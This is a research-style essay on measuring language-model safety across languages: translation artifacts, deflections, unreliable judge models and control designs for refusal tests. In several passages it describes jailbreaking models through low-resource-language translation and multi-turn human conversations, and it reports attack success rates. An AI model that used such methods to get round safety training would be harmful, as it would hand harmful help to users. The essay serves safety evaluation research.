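A language model used as a translator has also had safety training, so it may refuse to translate a harmful request or produce a milder version of it.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* used a translating model with instructions to preserve harmful intent exactly, but 978 of the 6,820 translations needed for two of its seven collections failed. An earlier trial run had produced apparent refusals, broken formatting and missing messages, but the paper doesn't break down the 978 failures by type. A first round of repairs recovered 392, and later rounds recovered all but four of the rest.

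Leaving out the prompts that failed to translate could have created a false gap between the languages' refusal rates. Suppose a model refuses the same 80 of 100 requests in two languages, including the 20 most explicit. If the translator declines to translate those 20, the translated test has only 80 requests, of which the model refuses 60. Its refusal rate appears to drop from 80% to 75%. Comparing only the requests that exist in both languages removes the false gap.

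Other failures are harder to notice. A language detector found that 274 supposed translations, 1.2% of those checked, were still in English. Most were from XSTest, a set of short safe and unsafe questions. These prompts show how the model behaves in English, so counting them as translations makes any gap between languages look smaller.

The researchers also checked whether translation had made any harmful requests harmless. A judge model labelled each prompt without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% harmless in translation. Much of this is probably due to the judge's inconsistency, because it matched the benchmarks' labels for only 88.7% of the English prompts. Its accuracy in the other languages was at most 3.5 percentage points lower, which gives a rough idea of how much translation might have contributed.

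The 99.6% rating for preserved meaning comes from the same judge, which this time was given each translation alongside its English source. That check may be too lenient, because the English shows the judge what the translation should mean, while the model under test gets only the translation.

### English prompts that models may already know

The English results can be misleading as well. Many benchmark prompts are public, and developers use public collections for safety training. A model trained on a prompt, or on close copies of it, may refuse it more reliably than a newly written request for the same thing, and even a perfect translation removes the familiar wording.

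Suppose a model refuses 99% of a benchmark's English prompts, 93% of newly written English prompts with the same content, and 92% of the Spanish translations. The Spanish refusal rate is 7 points below the rate for the original English prompts, but only 1 point below the rate for the new English prompts, whose wording is as unfamiliar to the model as the Spanish.

The evidence for this is indirect. One piece is the suspicion, mentioned earlier, that Claude had trained on MultiJail prompts. The hot-wiring prompt may be another. Zhang and colleagues found an unusually large safety gap for this prompt in at least eight of the nine other languages. The translations are unlikely to have all failed so badly, so something about the English version probably made models refuse it very reliably. They may have seen the question in training, or "hot-wire" may indicate the crime more clearly than the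 phrases in other languages do. Nobody seems to have measured how much familiarity raises English refusals in general.

Writing the prompts in English first can also make a model less likely to refuse the English versions. Many MultiJail prompts come from attempts to get harmful answers in English, so any persuasive wording in them may work best in that language.

### Why the bias has no fixed direction

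If translation softens a harmful request, models tend to refuse it less often. They may also refuse a garbled request less often, but they give less help with the harmful task because they answer a different question or none. If the original contains text meant to get past safety training, a clumsy translation can weaken that text and increase refusals.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found both lower and higher refusal rates in Bengali than in English, depending on the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions in English and 80.6% in Bengali. On WildJailbreak prompts, which hide a harmful request in a longer story or role-play, its refusal rate rose from 28.9% in English to 56.7% in Bengali, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 18.9% to 60.0%. When the models did not refuse, their answers were also less harmful outside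 English.

The researchers suggest that the models follow long role-plays less competently in other languages. Translation could also have made the role-plays less persuasive without changing their intent, which the judge rated as preserved in 99.7% of the WildJailbreak translations.

Translation doesn't always shift safety in the same direction, which also weakens an argument by Zhang and colleagues that translation is unlikely to explain their main findings. They tested 16 models, most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. The unsafe rate was highest in English in 22 of these. They reason that if translated prompts were simply less familiar to the models, the models should have given more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English. That follows only if unfamiliar wording always leads to more unsafe answers.

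They also point out that every model received the same prompts, yet the pattern was concentrated in certain model families, including all the Grok configurations. This is better evidence, although models from different companies train on different texts and may react differently to the same wording. Finally, they argue that translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, but quality scores hardly measure translationese.

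### Do better translations get more harmful answers?

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) argue that poor translation can make models look safer than they are. They tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Single MultiJail prompts, translated with Google Translate, seldom produced harmful responses. Only DeepSeek had harmful response rates above 10%, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

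They contrast these results with a rate of 83%, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues' 2023 test of GPT-3.5 in Swahili. But the rate for plain Swahili prompts in that test was 7.9%. The 83% figure almost certainly comes from the version with an added jailbreak instruction, so the contrast does not show that models have improved.

The paper's main evidence comes from 55 conversations in which people had spread a harmful request over several English messages. In the automated condition, Google Translate translated the messages and a program sent them in a fixed order. In the human condition, native speakers corrected the first translated message and then continued the conversation themselves. The table shows the share of conversations with a harmful outcome.

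| Language | Automated (%) | Human (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

(The paper's conclusion gives gains of 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, which do not match these results.)

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation, rather than stronger safety training, kept the automated rates low in isiZulu and isiXhosa. However, the rate also rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The human testers could adapt to each reply, send up to ten messages and stop as soon as they got a harmful answer. If this freedom helped as much in isiXhosa as in English, the gain left for better translation is

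12.3 − 15.3 = −3.0 points,

and the result for isiZulu is almost the same. The high starting rate in English left less room to improve there, but allowing for that makes the case for translation weaker still. Human involvement multiplied the odds of a harmful outcome by 2.8 in English, compared with 1.6 in isiXhosa and 1.7 in isiZulu. Adapting may have helped less in languages that the models handle badly, in which case better translation could still have contributed, but the study can't show that it did.

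Individual skill clearly mattered. The isiZulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, and the lowest was below the 49% for machine translation. The human testers also used only three models, while the automated rates seem to be averages over all seven, since each equals a whole number of conversations out of 7 × 55 = 385. The three did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the automated test.

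Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and harmful outcomes. Correlations that high were probably calculated from averages for a handful of languages. The languages with the worst machine translations may also be the ones the models handle least well.

The models' replies are better evidence for a translation effect. In the automated conversations, models gave more gibberish and unrelated answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa than in the other languages, as one would expect if the prompts were garbled. But a model that is weak in isiXhosa could also give such answers to a well-written prompt.

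## Does a missing refusal mean harmful help?

In English, a capable model almost always understands a harmful request and then either declines or answers it, so two labels are usually enough. In a language the model handles badly, many of its answers are deflections, which neither refuse the request nor give harmful help. A tester who sorts answers into "refused" and "not refused" counts all the deflections as safety failures, while one who sorts answers into "harmful" and "not harmful" counts them as successes.

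Three labels (refusal, unsafe compliance and deflection) avoid both mistakes. Suppose a tester sends a model the same 100 harmful prompts in English and in another language:

| Answers to 100 harmful prompts | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 8 |
| Deflections | 0 | 32 |

Refusals fall by 30 points, which looks like a collapse of safety training. But harmful answers also fall, from 10 to 8, so on that count the model is slightly safer outside English. A third measure is the harmful share of on-topic answers, which leaves out the deflections:

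English: 10 ÷ (90 + 10) = 10.0%

other language: 8 ÷ (60 + 8) = 11.8%

On this measure the model is slightly less safe outside English. The 8 measures how much harmful help the model gives today, while the 11.8% is a better measure of whether its safety training carried over to the other language, although the 68 prompts that the model understood may differ from the 32 that it didn't.

The count of 8 harmful answers may also change with the next version of the model. If that version understands the language properly, it will give on-topic answers in place of the 32 deflections. If those are all refusals, the total will stay at 8. If they split in the same proportions as the current on-topic answers, it will be about 12. If all 32 are harmful, it will be 40.

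### Harmful answers as a share of what?

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, built the distinction into their measures. (This is a different Shen from the one behind the Forbidden Question Set.) They machine-translated harmful prompts into nine high-resource and nine low-resource languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (meaning refusals) and irrelevant. From these counts they calculated two rates:

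following rate = 1 − irrelevant ÷ all answers

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

In the high-resource languages, at least 98% of the answers were on topic and at most 2% of those were harmful. In the low-resource languages, the following rate ranged from 65% in Kamba to 82% in Armenian, and the harmful rate from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo. The averages are about 74% and 30%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% and 35%, which do not match its results for the individual languages.)

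The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so multiplying it by the following rate gives the attack success rate, the share of all prompts that get a harmful answer. For Kamba, this is 0.28 × 0.65 = 18%. Across the nine low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave about 22 harmful answers, 52 refusals and 26 irrelevant answers per 100 prompts. GPT-4 was less safe in these languages by either measure, but treating the 30% harmful rate as an attack success rate would overstate attack success by about a third.

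In a second experiment, the choice of measure reverses the result. Shen and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training, and the chat version, which Meta had trained for safety. The first two columns are their figures. The last column is the product of the first two, and it is approximate because it multiplies averages.

| Model | Languages | Harmful share of on-topic answers (%) | On-topic answers (%) | Harmful share of all prompts (%) |
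|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | High-resource | 77.4 | 33.0 | 25.5 |
| Before training | Low-resource | 80.4 | 24.8 | 19.9 |
| Chat version | High-resource | 35.6 | 90.8 | 32.3 |
| Chat version | Low-resource | 57.0 | 36.8 | 21.0 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that safety training works less well in low-resource languages, because the harmful rate fell by 42 points in the high-resource group and by only 23 in the low-resource group. But the chat version gave harmful answers to a larger share of all prompts in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Irrelevant answers kept the low-resource rate down, as they did for Llama2-chat on MultiJail, and here they made up nearly two thirds of the total.

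The absolute rates may be unreliable. Deng and colleagues found that Llama2-chat gave unsafe answers to only 2.2% of MultiJail prompts in high-resource languages, compared with about 32% here. The two studies used different prompts, but they also used different labels, and Shen and colleagues write that they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation.

They trace the gap to the small amount of text in low-resource languages in the model's original training. As evidence, they fine-tuned ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with extra multilingual training, on the same safety examples as the original. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than the original's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap.

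### Fewer refusals in seven African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the three labels to much newer models. The benchmark covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 labelled the models' answers.

Across 16 models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in six of the African languages (the average omits isiXhosa, for which some results are missing). Deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while unsafe answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. A plain mean of the 16 models gives 16.7% for unsafe answers in the African languages, which would make the rise even smaller. Deflections increased in every model except Gemma-3-27B. Unsafe answers increased in ten models and decreased in six, with by far the largest increase in Claude Haiku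 4.5, from 13.9% to 32.6%.

Akinode and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in these languages is comprehension. That fits the averages, but they combine three sets of prompts with different results. The first set was translated directly from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark. For the second, native speakers first adapted the same prompts to African settings, for instance by naming local institutions. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote new prompts in English, which translators then adapted to each language. The table averages results over all the African languages tested and the nine models for which the paper gives detailed results.

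| Prompts | Language | Refusal (%) | Deflection (%) | Unsafe answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly translated | English | 92.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| | African | 74.2 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| Adapted to Africa | English | 76.0 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| | African | 59.3 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Written in Nigeria | English | 69.8 | 7.7 | 22.5 |
| | African | 56.9 | 23.0 | 20.1 |

With the directly translated prompts, which most resemble those in other studies, about half of the lost refusals became unsafe answers. Deflections accounted for the whole loss only with the prompts from Nigeria. One possible reason is that models refuse the JailbreakBench prompts very reliably in English, perhaps because the wording was in their training data, so their refusal rate can drop by more.

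The adapted and African-written prompts drew more unsafe answers than the translated ones, so Akinode and colleagues also argue that benchmarks made only by translation underestimate the risk. But the gap was wider in English, and the prompts from Nigeria were harder by design, since the researchers had discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. The higher rates are therefore mostly due to harder prompts, not language.

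A model can also deflect a prompt it understands. The judge's instructions put irrelevant, incomplete and evasive answers under one label, and Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, a language it surely understands. Deflections of harmless prompts are better evidence of poor comprehension, because models have less reason to evade them. Eight models deflected an average of 12.6% of harmless prompts in English and 27.9% in six African languages.

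### When deflections turn into harmful answers

If a model deflects because it does not understand the prompt, making it easier to understand should reduce deflections. Akinode and colleagues tested this on the prompts from Nigeria, using code-switched versions that mix an African language with English. A language model drafted these versions, and bilingual speakers rewrote any that sounded unnatural.

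For 10 of the 12 models with complete data, the average deflection rate fell when English was mixed in. It rose for the other two, by 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 points for Qwen-3.5-27B, so the effect is less reliable than the paper claims. Unsafe answers became more common in four models and less common in eight, mostly by small amounts.

Gemini 3.1 is the exception. Its deflection rate fell from about 60% to 9%, while its unsafe rate rose from under 3% to 27% and its refusal rate from 37% to 64%. The low unsafe rate on purely African-language prompts had concealed how often the model would help with harmful requests, and how often it would refuse them.

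This also helps explain why mixing languages had the opposite effect in some earlier tests. Yoo and colleagues replaced plain English with sentences that mixed about eight languages, which made the requests harder to follow, while TukaBench replaced part of an African-language prompt with English, which usually made it easier to follow.

Better models can have the same effect as easier prompts. On the Amharic versions of the prompts from Nigeria, Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 13.1% of the time, refused 37% of the time, and deflected 50.1% of the time. Its successor, Grok-4.3, gave unsafe answers 18.4% of the time, refused 54% of the time, and deflected 27.4% of the time. The newer model would therefore seem less safe to someone who looked only at unsafe answers, but safer to someone who looked only at refusals.

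### Can a judge model tell the three apart?

These rates depend on the judge model, which may understand the language no better than the model being tested. To check GPT-4.1's labels, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers of each of six languages label 250 answers that five models gave to the same 50 prompts. The table shows how often three judge models agreed with the majority of the human labels.

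| Language | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 3.5 (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| All six | 65.1 | 69.5 | 68.2 |

The human labels were split almost equally among the three categories, so guessing alone would produce about 33% agreement. Allowing for that, GPT-4.1's overall kappa is:

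κ ≈ (0.651 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.48

For comparison, GPT-4's kappa in the MultiJail pilot was 0.86, and Zhou and colleagues' two judges almost always agreed on refusals.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than errors by the judges. In Amharic, the three annotators each chose a different label for 14% of the answers, compared with under 2% in Igbo. The annotators also saw the English version of each prompt, while GPT-4.1 saw only the translation.

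The labelling errors may have made the rate of unsafe answers look too low in the main results. For the five models in the human check, GPT-4.1's labels on the whole benchmark average 66% refusals, 16% deflections and 18% unsafe answers in the six languages. On the 50 checked prompts, human labellers found 35% refusals, 32% deflections and 33% unsafe answers. These prompts may have been harder than the rest, though the paper calls them representative. If they are, GPT-4.1 mislabelled many deflections and unsafe answers as refusals, and the true rate of unsafe answers in these languages is almost twice the rate in the main results. Nobody labelled the English answers by hand, so the comparison with English can't be corrected.

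The false gap that an uneven judge creates is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of all other answers that it wrongly calls unsafe. Then

measured unsafe rate = *su* + *f*(1 − *u*)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Igbo. In English, the judge flags 95% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, which gives a measured unsafe rate of 11.3%. In Igbo, it flags only 70% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, which gives 16%. The model would seem less safe in Igbo even though the judge misses more of its unsafe answers there.

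### Larger judges and translated answers

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that using a bigger or more multilingual judge did not make verdicts more consistent across languages. They gave judges the same content in different languages and measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters. The verdicts varied widely across languages, even for advanced models. The largest open judges they tested had about 70 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models of 2026. Consistency is also only a minimum requirement, since a judge can make the same mistake in every language.

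Other evidence also suggests that judge models can be unreliable in multilingual tests. *The Language Barrier* includes a test of a reward model, which scores answers while another model is being trained. Although the reward model was trained on preference data in several languages, it picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a study of Indian languages in which the average kappa between people and a judge model was 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored one at a time. Labelling an answer as refused or unsafe is closer to scoring one at a time. In several other studies in the review, no people checked the judge's results.

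Another approach is to translate the answers into English before judging them, as Yong and colleagues did in 2023 for their human labels. The judge then works in its best language, but the translation can add errors. It may turn a garbled answer into fluent English, making a deflection look like usable help, or garble an answer that a native speaker could have used.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares the two approaches directly. It measures the Safety Cost, the helpfulness that safety training takes away on harmless prompts, by comparing four open models with their abliterated versions, which have lost most of their ability to refuse. GPT-5-mini judged which answer to each prompt was more helpful, and the Safety Cost is the rate at which the abliterated version won. The researchers then translated three models' answers from Chinese, Korean and Thai into English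 and repeated 2,700 of these comparisons.

After translation, the result changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any combination of model, language and benchmark, and the overall average moved from 0.587 to 0.581. The correlation between individual scores before and after translation was 0.78, so many of them changed, but the changes largely cancelled out in the averages.

This is reassuring for a study of helpfulness in those three languages. It's weaker evidence for refusal tests, because the judge was comparing two answers in the same language, and an error that affects both may cancel out. A label such as "unsafe" applies to a single answer, so errors can't cancel out in this way. Translation software also handles Chinese, Korean and Thai far better than Igbo. A difference of 0.07 is 7 percentage points, which would be enough to create or hide many of the language gaps in refusal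 tests.

Yoon and colleagues also checked the judge against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs of answers per language. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65, so the judge was about equally reliable in all three.

### Why testers need harmless prompts too

A model that refuses every prompt in a language looks safe in that language, so a tester has to compare how often it refuses harmful prompts with how often it refuses similar harmless ones. JailbreakBench includes such pairs. For example, one harmful prompt is a request for ways to cheat in an online exam, and its harmless counterpart is a request for ways to get an edge in one.

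The table shows TukaBench results for two models on the directly translated prompts. The last column is the difference between the two refusal rates, which would be 100 for a perfect model and zero for one whose refusals don't depend on whether a prompt is harmful.

| Model | Language | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | English | 98 | 41 | 57 |
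| | Yoruba | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 99 | 72 | 27 |
| | Yoruba | 79 | 59 | 20 |

In Yoruba, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused harmful prompts barely more often than harmless ones, much as Aziz and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B. Its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 41% in English to 15% in Yoruba because it had mostly stopped refusing anything, so the drop isn't evidence of improvement. GPT-5.2 refused far more harmful prompts in Yoruba, partly because it refused more prompts of both kinds.

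The rates for harmless prompts are surprisingly high, and the judge may have inflated them. The paper's published instructions for the judge describe every prompt as a harmful request, and the paper gives no separate version for harmless prompts. With these instructions, the judge might mislabel good answers to harmless questions. Differences between languages are probably more reliable than the rates themselves, provided that the judge errs equally in both languages.

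Safety training can also make answers to harmless questions less useful, which a test that only counts refusals would miss. Yoon and colleagues used prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. On the two less extreme of their three benchmarks, safety training mostly added few refusals, yet the judge often still preferred the abliterated model's answer. When both models answered, this was mainly because the safety-trained model gave less practical or less complete information.

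The loss was uneven across languages in two of the four models. Averaged over five other languages, Safety Cost was 19.3 percentage points higher than in English for Gemma-3-27B and 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5-72B. The judge's preference for longer answers explained part of these gaps, which shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On prompts that did not sound dangerous, the gap was 6.2 points for Gemma and practically zero for Qwen. Safety training therefore seems to reduce these models' helpfulness more in other languages than in English mainly when a question resembles a harmful one.

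Yoon and colleagues write that speakers of other languages "consistently" bear a higher cost, but the results for their other two models do not match this claim. Llama-3.3-70B's average gap was 0.6 points, and Qwen3-32B's cost was 10.3 points lower outside English. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that does not take effect in other languages. But on harmful MultiJail prompts, Qwen3's unsafe rate was 6.7% in English and 3.5% to 10.2% in the five other languages, so its safety training was clearly working in all of them.

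## Which experiments separate language from translation?

Comparing a model's refusal rates on English prompts and their translations gives a single difference, which combines the language effect with the translation effect. To separate them, a tester needs at least one more set of prompts, such as English prompts translated into another language and back, or prompts written by native speakers. Refusal tests with such controls seem to be rare, if they exist at all, so much of the evidence on how well the controls work comes from knowledge tests, machine translation research and studies of how models use tools.

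### Translating the prompts back into English

Let *T* be a translator from English into Spanish and *B* a translator from Spanish into English. For an English prompt *x*, *T*(*x*) is the Spanish version, and *B*(*T*(*x*)) is an English prompt that has made the round trip. If *r* is the refusal rate over the whole set of prompts, then

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*T*(*x*)) = [*r*(*x*) − *r*(*B*(*T*(*x*)))] + [*r*(*B*(*T*(*x*))) − *r*(*T*(*x*))]

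The first bracket compares two sets of English prompts that differ only in wording, so it estimates the translation effect. The second compares English and Spanish prompts that have both been through translation, and estimates the language effect.

Suppose a model refuses 96% of the original prompts, 90% of the back-translated ones and 84% of the Spanish ones. Then

96 − 84 = (96 − 90) + (90 − 84) = 6 + 6,

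and rewording and language each account for half of the drop.

The equation holds for any back-translations because the middle rate cancels out. The interpretation is less secure because it requires the back-translated prompts to contain exactly the changes that the first translation made. The second translation can undo some of those changes or add new ones.

The Spanish diary prompt shows both possibilities. *Leer el diario* can mean reading a diary or reading a newspaper, but a translator into English has to choose one. If the translator chooses "diary", the English prompt matches the original harmful request while the Spanish prompt remains ambiguous, so the effect of the ambiguity is counted in the language bracket. If the translator chooses "newspaper", the English prompt becomes plainly harmless, unlike the Spanish prompt, and the translation bracket is too large.

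In the example, suppose that English prompts with exactly the changes introduced by the Spanish translation would have had a refusal rate of 87%, and that the second translation repaired some of those changes, raising the rate to 90%. The true translation effect is then 9 points and the language effect is 3. If the second translation instead added errors that lowered the rate from 94% to 90%, the translation effect is 2 points and the language effect is 10.

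*Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of image generators and prompts in dialect, uses one model to write the dialect versions and another to translate them back into standard English. It argues that the round trip accumulates errors from both translations, so the match with the original gives a lower bound on the quality of the first translation. This is right if errors only accumulate, but a second model that guesses the intended meaning can make the first translation look better than it was.

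In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) used back-translation on multiple-choice knowledge questions that exist in English and Chinese. They translated the Chinese versions into English and gave three OpenAI models both English versions. The models were right 2.2 percentage points less often on the back-translated questions (95% interval 0.1 to 4.4). Without one model that often failed to answer with a single letter, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero.

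Lin and colleagues list three reasons why such a difference might not measure the effect of the first translation. The second translation adds noise, it may produce correct but unnatural English, and some content is harder to translate in one direction than the other.

As a precaution, they excluded questions whose back-translation shared too little wording with the original, 15 of 228 in the larger test. This correctly removed two questions whose published Chinese and English versions were entirely different. But it also tends to remove the questions that the first translation changed most, which pushes the estimated translation effect towards zero. A similar filter in a refusal test might remove the prompts that translation had softened.

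Zhou and colleagues also translated their prompts back into English, but only to check the translations. A tester who already has back-translations could also run them on the models under test as a control condition, with little extra work.

### Paraphrasing the prompts in English

The 6-point drop between the original and back-translated prompts could have two causes. Any rewording removes phrasing that may have been in the model's training data, and translation may also soften the request. English paraphrases can help distinguish these causes.

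For this control, a writer or a program rewrites each prompt in fluent English, keeping its meaning and bluntness and changing about as much of the wording as the round trip did. If the model refuses 94% of these paraphrases, the loss of familiar wording accounts for 2 of the 6 points, and changes specific to translation account for the other 4.

The paraphrases hold the language and meaning fixed, so they measure only the model's sensitivity to wording. They are a poor control if they change different parts of the prompt than the translation does. Replacing "explain how to" with "describe the way to" changes about as many words as replacing "hot-wire" with "start without a key", but the second change is much more likely to affect a refusal. So it isn't enough to match paraphrases and back-translations by the number of changed words.

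Testing several paraphrases of each prompt shows how much the refusal rate changes when only the wording does. If five sets of English paraphrases have refusal rates between 91% and 97%, a 3-point gap between English and Spanish is no larger than differences that wording alone produces.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, provide some evidence of how much rewording a prompt can affect safety results. They replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labelled gaps, translated the remaining template, and filled the gaps directly in the target language. They also included two paraphrases of each template in each language. For 500 adversarial prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a misleading frame, the paraphrases drew more unsafe answers than the main version from all seven models tested, by up to 3.7 points. The paraphrases of 200 direct requests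 from HarmBench did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that paraphrasing a direct request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing an adversarial prompt alters its frame.

The words that filled the gaps in a template also affected whether the model gave an unsafe answer. Most unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some fillings but not others. A tester who tried only one filling per template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail.

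On the HarmBench requests, the attack success rate against Olmo-3.1-32B was 0% in English and averaged 13.7% for the translated prompts, while the rate against Llama-3.3-70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the English rates come from the original prompts, while the translated prompts had also gone through templates, new fillings and paraphrasing. The pipeline also produces English prompts that go through every step except translation, which would be a fairer baseline.

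Another way to isolate the effect of wording is to change the model's training text. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes two small models, one trained on ordinary English text and the other on the same documents translated into Spanish and back. Both are then tested on ordinary English knowledge questions, so any difference in their scores should come mainly from how familiar the phrasing is, apart from the effect of any content lost in translation. A similar experiment with safety training examples could show how much refusals depend on familiar phrasing.

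### The crossed design

A crossed design needs only one translation of each prompt, compared with two for back-translation, but it requires two sets of prompts. English speakers write one set in English, and speakers of another language, L, write the other in L. The tester translates each set into the other language and sends the model both versions of every prompt.

Let λ be the change in the refusal rate when a prompt is in L instead of English, and κ the change when a prompt is a translation instead of an original. Both are negative if they lower refusals. Suppose that the English-written requests have a refusal rate of *a* in their original form, and that the L-written requests would have a rate of *b* if their authors had written them in English. The four rates are then:

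| | Shown in English | Shown in L | Change from English to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written in English** | *a* | *a* + λ + κ | λ + κ |
| **Written in L** | *b* + κ | *b* + λ | λ − κ |

In the first row, the English prompt is the original and the L prompt is the translation, so the change from English to L is the language effect plus the translation effect. In the second row, the English prompt is the translation, so the translation effect is subtracted instead. The average of the two changes is the language effect, λ, and half their difference (first minus second) is the translation effect, κ.

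Suppose the refusal rate falls from 96% to 84% for the English-written prompts and from 88% to 86% for the L-written ones. The changes are −12 and −2, so

λ = (−12 − 2) ÷ 2 = −7

κ = (−12 + 2) ÷ 2 = −5

The language lowers the refusal rate by 7 points, and translation lowers it by another 5. Someone running a standard test, which uses only prompts originally written in English, would have attributed the whole 12-point drop to the language.

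The two sets can contain different requests, because each change is measured between two versions of the same request. Comparing the originals in the two languages directly, 96% and 86%, would give a gap of 10 points. Three of those points come from differences between the two sets of requests, since *a* is 96 and *b* is 93.

The calculation assumes that translation does the same damage in both directions. Translation software may well produce better English than Igbo, however. If κ₁ is the effect of translating into L and κ₂ the effect of translating into English, the two equations become

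λ + κ₁ = −12

λ − κ₂ = −2

There are now three unknowns (the language effect λ, the effect κ₁ of translation into L, and the effect κ₂ of translation into English) but only two equations. The results fit λ = −7 with κ₁ = κ₂ = −5, but they also fit λ = −4 with κ₁ = −8 and κ₂ = −2. They do fix the sum of the two translation effects at −10. If translation never raises refusals, λ must also lie between the two observed changes, −12 and −2. It is −12 if all the damage occurs in translation into English, and −2 if it all occurs in translation into L. Even this range can be wrong for prompts that contain text meant to get past safety training, because a clumsy translation can make a model refuse them more often.

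The design also assumes that the language effect is the same for both sets of requests and that neither set is familiar to the model. Suppose familiar benchmark wording accounted for 3 points of the 96%. With unfamiliar wording, the first change would have been −9, which gives λ = −5.5 and κ = −3.5. Writing new prompts in both languages avoids this problem.

A tester doesn't have to write the whole L set from scratch. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that the Aya Red-teaming dataset contains harmful prompts collected directly in eight languages, each labeled global or local. The global prompts would be good candidates because they don't depend on knowledge of one country, though newer models may have been trained on older public prompts.

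Researchers who evaluate translation software have long used test sets of this kind. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) describes the tests at an annual conference, in which about half of the sentences were originally written in each language. Results can differ between the two halves. In one Turkish-to-English comparison, the systems' rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.703, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

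*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) recommends, as one option for fairer tests, the simpler approach of writing the material in a language other than English and translating it into English and all the others. For example, harmful prompts written in Turkish could be translated into both English and Spanish. Because both versions are translations, a translation effect of equal size cancels out, and the difference between their results estimates the language effect. The method needs only one group of writers. It fails if translation into one of the two languages is worse, which is likely when one is English and the other has few resources.

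### Changing the translator

An even easier experiment is to translate the same English prompts with two different systems. If the language effect is λ and the translation effects are κ₁ and κ₂, the measured changes from English are λ + κ₁ and λ + κ₂, and subtracting them leaves κ₁ − κ₂. This difference shows how much the choice of translator matters, but it can't detect a change that both translators make, such as softening the same slang.

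Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, ran such a swap. They gave models a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help carry it out, and recorded whether the model used a tool to fetch the page. A model that fetched the page did not stop at the first opportunity, but it had not yet complied, since it could still refuse after reading the page.

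On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. The researchers then retranslated the Hindi and Igbo requests with a second system and repeated the test on the four proprietary models.

| Increase over English in page fetches | First translator (points) | Second translator (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 34.2 | 29.7 | 4.5 |
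| Hindi | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

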